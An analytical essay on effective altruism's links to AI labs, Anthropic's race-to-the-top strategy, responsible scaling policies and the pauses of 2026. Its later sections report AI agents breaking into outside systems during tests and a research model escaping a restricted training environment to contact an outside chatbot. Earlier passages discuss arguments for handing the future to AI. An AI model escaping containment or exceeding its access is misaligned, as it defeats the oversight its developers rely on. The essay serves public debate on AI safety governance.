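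He cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to such AIs and 0.01% to humans. In his view, utilitarians who had to choose between the AIs and humans would choose the AIs. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of everything. In that case, an AI company employee might release a system that could take over, and accept some risk of extinction, if they thought that AIs would govern better and that human control would deprive the future of a vast amount of happiness.

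This is a fair account of where strict utilitarianism can lead. The compromise doesn't answer the argument, because 0.01% of a vast future could still hold far more wellbeing than eight billion human lives, and a strict utilitarian would want that share too. Hendrycks has much less evidence that people at the labs think this way. He lists marriages and a shared house at Anthropic, which show who knew whom, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator. His best example is the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at Forethought and does want to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

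*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) also calls the movement "too open to handing the future to AI". This charge is milder than Hendrycks's, since people could hand over control and still live well, and it probably fits more effective altruists. Two attendees at the February summit volunteered that they would not count every future handed to AI as disempowerment. One made an exception for a successor species that humanity had deliberately empowered and that kept many human values.

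There seems to be no survey of how many effective altruists or lab employees would accept extinction. The usual figures come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Hendrycks cites another estimate by Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals accept extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. The 2024 figures are impressions from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. They cover the whole field, and the motives Critch lists include selfishness, hatred of humanity and love affairs with chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how many effective altruists would accept extinction.

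The best-known advocates of replacing humanity with AI aren't effective altruists. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has said that human extinction "would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) treats these "AI successionists" as a separate subculture, with an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks that few people hold this belief but that those who do are in "stations of great influence". He may be right, in which case the average opinion in the industry matters less than those of a few executives and senior researchers.

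Effective altruists have several replies to Hendrycks. On the EA Forum, one reader pointed out that even someone who wanted happy AI successors would first have to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would have no particular reason to make anyone happy, including other AIs. On this reasoning, a utilitarian who welcomes replacement by AI in principle should still want time for safety research.

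Another reply is that nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything. An earlier post on the forum had argued that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than a human one, so the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. But delay is easier to reverse than human extinction, because a surviving humanity can still create AIs if it later learns that they can flourish, while nobody can bring humanity back after learning that AIs feel nothing.

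Philosophers close to the movement have also argued against following any single moral theory to its logical conclusion. MacAskill and Ord have both defended spreading one's confidence over several theories, much as Bostrom's moral parliament does, and most of those theories forbid killing everyone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, was interviewed for a series on what should come after humanity. His answer appears in the title that the host, Faggella, gave the episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. That successor would be a whole civilisation rather than a single machine, though the title doesn't specify how much of it would be human.

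Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others according to how closely connected they are. One forum reader objected that Hendrycks had rejected impartiality mainly because he disliked its implications, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. The reader has a point, but a person can believe that strangers matter as much as neighbours without believing that eight billion people are replaceable.

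### What follows for the pace of AI

Effective altruism's ideas can support slowing AI development, speeding it up or neither. Someone who counts future generations, thinks AI very dangerous and expects researchers to use the extra time well has a strong reason to delay. Someone who counts only people now alive, puts the risk at 2% and expects AI to cure most diseases has a reason to hurry. A third person might think AI too dangerous to rush but still not slow down alone, because they expect a less careful company would take the lead. A lab's founders' ties to effective altruism therefore don't show what pace they will favour.

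## The case for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

Anthropic's founders thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and they started a company to build it. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful company will build it more safely than a careless one.
3. Safety researchers need the most capable models to work on, and a company needs revenue to pay for those models and to have a say in policy.
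4. Rivals will copy a successful company's good practices.

If all four are true, a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer, unless it does more harm by intensifying competition. Anthropic has acknowledged that risk for years. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a "difficult trade-off": safety research on powerful models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

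Amodei calls the copying of good practices the "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, he writes that Anthropic shows a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes other companies to adopt it. He says he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His example is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, which he calls X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better after reading Anthropic's risk reports.

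### Comparing the world with and without the lab

Effective altruists usually judge an action by comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital has two equally good applicants for a post, the doctor who gets it saves few lives that the other wouldn't have saved. By the same reasoning, an engineer who thinks frontier AI is dangerous might help build it at Anthropic but refuse the same job at OpenAI. One critic of Anthropic says dozens of its staff think this way. Amodei applied the test to the whole company, which he thought could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

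Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the careful lab another company would certainly build powerful AI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful lab exists, it has a 30% chance of building powerful AI first, and its AI has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rival builds it first, the risk is 19%, because the rival has copied some of the lab's practices. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 19% = 16.9%, 3.1 percentage points lower than without the lab.

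But the lab also makes the race tighter, so every company spends less time on testing. If that adds 2 points, the overall risk is 18.9% and the lab has still done good. If it adds 4 points, the risk is 20.9% and the world would be safer without the lab. The sign flips at 3.1 points. In general, the lab lowers the risk when

r < q(p − a) + (1 − q)c

where r is the risk added by fiercer competition, q the lab's chance of being first, p the risk without the lab, a the risk from the lab's own AI, and c the cut in rivals' risk through copying.

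| Change to the example | Added risk at which the lab starts to do harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 points |
| Rivals copy nothing | 2.4 |
| The lab's own AI has an 18% risk instead of 12% | 1.3 |
| The lab has a 60% chance of being first instead of 30% | 5.2 |

The 60% case shows why a careful lab would want to lead. But a leading lab probably also pushes its rivals harder, so it may add more risk, and the higher limit doesn't prove that it does more good.

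The example assumes that somebody was certain to build powerful AI even without the lab. If there were a one-in-five chance that nobody would, and the lab's arrival removed that chance, the risk without the lab would be only 16%. The lab would then increase the risk even if it did not intensify the race.

People who start such a lab also have to estimate how careful they will be, and they will tend to be the people with the highest opinion of their own judgment. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google DeepMind with the technology, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Each group may have been right that it would be more careful than the one before, but the result was three competing labs instead of one.

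### Would others have built it anyway?

It is hard to dispute in 2026 that other companies will build powerful AI, but this was much less obvious in 2019. Critics in the safety movement argue that Anthropic's future founders helped make it true. Four of the seven founders co-wrote a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. According to Anthropic, the founding team also led the effort to train GPT-3.

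Karen Hao describes how that happened in her history of OpenAI. Researchers at the time considered a project large if it used a few dozen chips, and Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Some colleagues preferred to enlarge the models gradually, but he wanted a lead long enough to do safety work before release. But OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, which he had not intended.

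According to Hao, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers for the means to catch up. A long critique on the EA Forum concludes that Anthropic's founders were "moderate accelerationists" from the start. Its author guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have come at least a few years later.

Hao's account also contains some evidence for the defence. Executives at Google and Meta turned their researchers down and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, nearly two years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Others at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, also wanted to scale up. Paul Christiano, who worked with the founders there, thinks the early scaling had a benefit, because if companies had waited while chips kept improving, they could later have made a much larger and more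 disruptive jump. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. His critics reply that when AI companies buy more chips, manufacturers build more.

The founders clearly did more than join a race that was already under way. That counts against their judgment in 2019, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should close now, because its rivals would carry on without it. Their plan to get ahead and then use the lead for safety failed at OpenAI because other people controlled the release. They control releases themselves at Anthropic, so they can hold a model back if they are willing to accept the consequences of the delay.

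Anthropic has delayed a general release for safety reasons at least once. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of Mythos, a class of models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners working to defend against such attacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

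### What safety research needs

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on the largest models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to convince anyone of the danger.

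Amodei gave a simple example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). A model with five billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) always failed when he asked it to add three-digit numbers, but a model with a hundred billion got 70% or 80% of the sums right. A researcher who had only the smaller model could have studied it for years without learning that a larger one would be able to add, and a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

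Anthropic says that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings or retrain it need to develop it themselves. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, therefore treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to safety work.

This is a good argument for having strong models, but a weaker one for having the strongest. In the 2022 interview, Amodei wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art", and he thought universities could do some of the research on models' inner workings without large models. Some developers have since published their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine those inner workings directly, though these are usually not the most capable models.

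The argument from policy influence does favour being a large and successful company. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's summary of the company's strategy, describes the aim as "a seat at the table" when governments and companies make the big decisions. Amodei credits Anthropic with a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But a company can also use its influence for purposes other than safety. Anthropic's critics point to a draft federal bill it shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

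### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The recruiting story is the most direct evidence for a race to the top, but it comes from the man whose strategy it supports, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Applicants to Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its practices even if they want the job for the salary. Rivals could then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

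Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complained in his notes on Anthropic's 2023 document that it never explained why other labs would pay attention to published safety work. The best public answer is probably Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The timing suggests that they copied Anthropic but doesn't prove it, because an independent testing group, now called METR, was also promoting such policies, and the British government asked the leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

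A more recent case concerns embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access to a lab. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on AI has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry, though he doesn't say that Anthropic caused this. Perhaps the best testimony comes from a mostly critical post on LessWrong. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) grants that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices compared with what they would have been.

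AI companies copy a rival's safety method most readily when it also improves their products. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and others published a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's attempts at a task and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It later became a standard part of making chatbots because it makes them more useful as well as better behaved. Researchers still argue about whether it was really safety research, though Anthropic says that it was.

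Anthropic's biological safeguards are a less encouraging case. They are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and according to Amodei, rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. A lab can expect to gain from a practice that attracts recruits, but if it adopts a filter that annoys paying customers, it loses business to labs that don't. The race to the top therefore probably works well for cheap or popular practices and badly for expensive ones, including slower development.

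### The early promise not to race ahead

In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", trying to build models much bigger than everyone else's or stirring up excitement about the latest advances. He said it should set a good example and encourage others to do the same. For a while, the company acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude only in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. It also generally did not publish research on making models more capable.

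Even that restraint may not have slowed anyone down. Some people in the safety movement have wondered whether OpenAI heard about Claude and rushed to build ChatGPT, though the person who proposed this gave it a probability of about 30%. By the spring of 2023, Anthropic was planning a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, according to an investor pitch obtained by TechCrunch.

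By 2026 Anthropic had the several-month lead that Amodei described. It also had deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply, in which he treats the deals as ordinary business. Amodei told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. That is a reasonable explanation for a change of plan, but he presents the strategy as the one Anthropic has always had.

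Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people thought it had promised. One employee said they never had the impression, before joining, that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. Another said the aim was to stay close to the leading developers without taking the lead. In 2022 Amodei stated an intention, qualified with "I think", so "broken promise" is too strong. But that intention did change, and people who supported the company because of the original one have a fair complaint.

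Anthropic has also overstated how much its strategy depends on being first. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei contradicts this in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. He had already told Calvin that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

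### How much has Anthropic sped up the race?

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate by how much, and nobody else seems to have a good estimate.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, a defender in the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* pointed out that it was slightly better than GPT-4 on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out. The defender argued that this did not speed up the race much, and that nobody would imitate the safety practices of a company with no attractive products. Another reader granted the point but thought the perception of a race mattered more than the test scores.

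*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that so few labs are trying to build general AI that one more makes the goal look more real to other companies and countries, which then fear missing out. The author thinks this is more likely than a direct effect on when the technology arrives. The author expects competition to ease if Anthropic credibly stepped back from racing, though much would depend on how the company did it.

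The defence of Claude 3 was fair for a company that was catching up, but it doesn't apply to one that finished a powerful class of models months before its rivals and uses its own models to write most of its code. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre and other critics had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first".

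### Is the "top" high enough?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both races. He believes that even the best practices are still "woefully inadequate", in which case spreading them does not make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence. This matches the case in the invented example where the lab's own AI has an 18% risk instead of 12%, so a fairly small push to the race cancels the benefit. Mowshowitz sees even less reason for Anthropic to lead because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

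The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic took three possibilities seriously. If alignment is easy, a catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the AI, and Anthropic's work matters less. The case for Anthropic is strongest if alignment is difficult but solvable, because a careful lab can then find safe methods and spread them. If alignment is close to impossible, the company's job is to prove that and help get development stopped. Anthropic warned that the last case might look like the first until very powerful systems exist, so a good safety record with today's models can't show which one is true. Amodei still thinks safe AI is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

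CA23 infers from Anthropic's actions a strategy quite different from the one Amodei describes. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause, use its lead to do alignment research, and go on to build superintelligence in the hope of a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed but offers several points in its defence. It argues that lasting protection from extinction is very hard to achieve, that this is one of the few complete plans for achieving it, and that the plan might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. It adds that Anthropic's current models are obviously better aligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very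 moral, which might explain why Anthropic would want to gather power for itself, though many of the company's critics would take that as a reason to fear it.

The post's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use. Events in 2026 make this plausible. In October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Rivals may be further behind on other abilities. A month might be too short even for the brief late pause that Bostrom favours. To pause for longer, Anthropic would have to give up its lead or get its rivals to pause too.

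Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, objects to treating the AI race as unchangeable. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), written under his forum name, he says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". On this view, a founder who justifies building the technology by saying that rivals would build it anyway must also try to get those rivals to slow down.

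## What Anthropic has meant by a pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause its own work if its safety measures fell behind its models. In June it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to pause. The two positions can be consistent, because "pause" has had at least four meanings in the debate about AI.

| Meaning | Who stops | What stops | What triggers it | What ends it |
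|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Every developer | Training of models above a set level | A public agreement or a government order | A set date, or a decision that it is safe to resume |
| Stopping rule | One company | Training or release of its next models | Its safeguards fall behind its models | The safeguards catch up |
| Conditional promise | One company, once its rivals do | Whatever the companies agree to stop | Proof that the rivals have stopped | The terms of the agreement, or a rival restarting |
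| Option | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | A later decision | A later decision |

A moratorium would bind companies that oppose it. A stopping rule binds only the company that adopts it, but it applies even if nobody else stops. A conditional promise has no effect until rivals stop too. An option to stop commits nobody to stopping, though creating one could take years of work on problems such as how to detect a secret training run.

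### The debate of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Work on weaker systems could continue. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

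No leading lab stopped. The signers had also set only a general standard for resuming, that developers should be confident the effects would be good and the risks manageable. They named nobody to judge whether a lab had met it.

Effective altruists and people close to the movement disagreed about a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that he had not signed the open letter because six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. When the EA Forum held a debate on pausing that September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She said that researchers would have only weak models to practise on, that capabilities could jump suddenly afterwards, and that development would move to less careful countries. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the American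 branch of the campaign group PauseAI, thought the movement should take its case to the public, which she believed was more sympathetic than insiders assumed.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise in an October 2023 essay called *We're Not Ready*. These policies are stopping rules that companies write for themselves. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, the world would soon pause work on more capable AI and on making more of the chips that large training runs need, until people knew how to go somewhat further with a negligible risk of catastrophe. He supported the policies because most people did not share his view and he was unsure whether a partial pause would help.

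Such a policy lists dangerous abilities in advance, along with the protections a company needs before it builds a model that has them. For example, the ability might be guiding an amateur through making a deadly virus, and the protection might be security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. If tests find the ability before the security is ready, the company stops. Someone who expects this to happen next year can support the rule, and so can someone who expects it in thirty years and thinks the rule won't hold companies back until then.

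Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called these policies "pauses done right" because, unlike the open letter, they include conditions for resuming. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied that the name "responsible scaling" implied that scaling would continue. He thought the thresholds were too vague, and that companies could use the policies to reassure governments while building whatever they had already planned. Paul Christiano, whose research group had helped develop the idea, conceded part of this. He wrote that even very good policies would leave a substantial risk, and that a long, global and properly enforced pause would be safer if the world were united behind it.

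Much of this disagreement was about whether a company would obey its own rule once obeying became expensive.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold. According to a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

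The rule affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the third level's protections, so it released the model with them. There is no public sign that the rule ever stopped a training run. This fits Campos's prediction, but a company that prepared its safeguards in time would also never need to stop.

Anthropic had also been making it easier for itself to loosen its restrictions. The 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A revision in October 2024 let Anthropic consider lower safeguards if any rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the size of the overall risk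 and press the American government to act.

The much larger revision came on 24 February 2026. The table compares the first policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind models | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements that Anthropic must meet | Some become recommendations for the whole industry |
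| Planning | Define the next safety level before reaching it | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
| Public reporting | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Broader "Risk Reports", with rules for outside review |
| Competitors | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency | An appendix of commitments that relate to competitors |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the example of RAND's Security Level 4, a safeguard that Anthropic now recommends to every frontier company instead of requiring of itself. That level is meant to withstand most hacking operations by the most capable states. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place, so the promises it withdrew were about future models.

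*Time* reported that the new policy contains a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is still a stopping rule, but it is much easier to avoid than the old one. Under the 2023 policy, a failed test and a missing safeguard were enough to require a pause, whether or not executives thought the company was ahead.

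Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the revision. Semafor quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. As GovAI explains the argument, a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind, which would be bad for safety. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

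In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. He adds that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, it is hard to see why anyone else would.

Anthropic did not break its promise in a narrow sense, because the policy always allowed the board to amend it and nobody has shown that the company violated the old rule while it was in force. But the critics have the stronger argument about the promise's purpose. The risk that rivals might race ahead was well known in 2023, and the first policy allowed an exception for it only in an emergency. A stopping rule is useful because it applies even when stopping puts the company at a disadvantage. If a company cancels the rule to avoid that disadvantage, people who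 relied on it lose the assurance they thought they had.

### The statement of June 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Favaro leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, and Clark is an Anthropic co-founder. Besides the figures on code, *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the best Claude model could complete, by itself, software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, the best one could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

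They also tested research judgment, which they regarded as the main thing the models still lacked. They found 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for a model from November 2025 and 64% for one from April 2026. This sample favours the models, because the researchers had chosen badly every time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' step only about 20% of the time.

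Another experiment concerned the alignment problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence that AI could soon do that research without human researchers, and Favaro and Clark did not claim that it would.

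Their request was also modest. They wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic would do research and help build systems that let developers check whether others had really stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify.

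Favaro and Clark asked for the option to pause. Their sentence about Anthropic's own conduct is close to a conditional promise, but "we expect" makes it a forecast. They set no date and didn't offer to stop first. They wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left all three open. They acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

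They also thought the condition would be very hard to meet. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree to stop on the same terms. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheated could take the lead. Arms control treaties solved similar problems, but only after decades of building trust, and Favaro and Clark wrote that "we don't have that long". A sceptic could reasonably say that Anthropic had offered to stop only in circumstances it did not expect to arise. The best reply is that Anthropic also offered to help bring those circumstances about, and outsiders can check whether it does.

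Many readers thought Anthropic had demanded a pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". SiliconANGLE (2026) described Anthropic's solution as a global agreement to pause or at least slow down. Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause, which both outlets misreported as a call to use it. Quartz (2026) more accurately reported a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together, and Scientific American wrote that companies "should be ready to slow down". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) did not mention a pause in its headline. The mistaken reports may have helped Anthropic's reputation for caution, but they also left it open to charges of hypocrisy when it kept training models.

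That criticism came within a week. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose comments Willison (2026) reproduced, opposes slowing down but wanted to show what someone who favours it should do. He proposed that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, but let everyone else have it. He argued that the frontier could not then advance, "by definition", and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. His proposal wouldn't stop progress, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. But it would weaken the leader's advantage, and Anthropic could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

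### What the companies stopped in the summer

The first real halts followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored these tasks one by one under tighter security. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, so it can also learn to cheat.

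OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives a second reason, early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critically dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning because it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. Many other tasks involving Astra would wait until they met the new security standard. But Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products had continued, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still planned to release Astra. The new monitoring may slow the company for longer than the pause did, since it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

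Anthropic first responded by distinguishing itself from its rival, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, on 31 August, it disclosed a partial pause of its own. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests of their hacking skills, and a further test by the UK AI Security Institute had gone wrong in a similar way.

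According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning in the riskier "environments", the simulated settings in which models practise. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Since the halt followed incidents in July and lasted several weeks, Anthropic had probably already stopped some training when it said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

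Anthropic had taken a less visible step in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had found that the environments were multiplying faster than staff could check them, and that some training had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. The company found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic made these expensive decisions after dropping its stopping rule, so it was still willing to put safety first in some cases where no published promise required it.

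None of this stopped Anthropic's models from getting better. The company released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed the pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that Anthropic planned to use only internally. Keeping such a model from the public lowers the risk of misuse but does little to slow recursive self-improvement, which depends on what a lab can do with its models in private.

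OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. An alarm sounded within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the suspension covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. This was broader than either company's earlier halt. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

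OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after stopping for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. In the meantime, a rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did would not have known from public announcements that it could start again.

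### Which kind of pause were these?

The summer's halts were closest to a stopping rule. Each company stopped because its own safeguards had failed and resumed as it improved them, without waiting for a rival. But neither was simply following a rule it had published. OpenAI referred to a danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework but said it needed an approach that went beyond that document, and Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, who welcomed the halts but called them "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted predictable slowdowns across the whole frontier that outsiders could verify.

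Both companies describe the pauses as a response to specific security failures. Some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, but the companies' accounts give little support for this. Anthropic treats the statement as part of a separate effort to coordinate the field.

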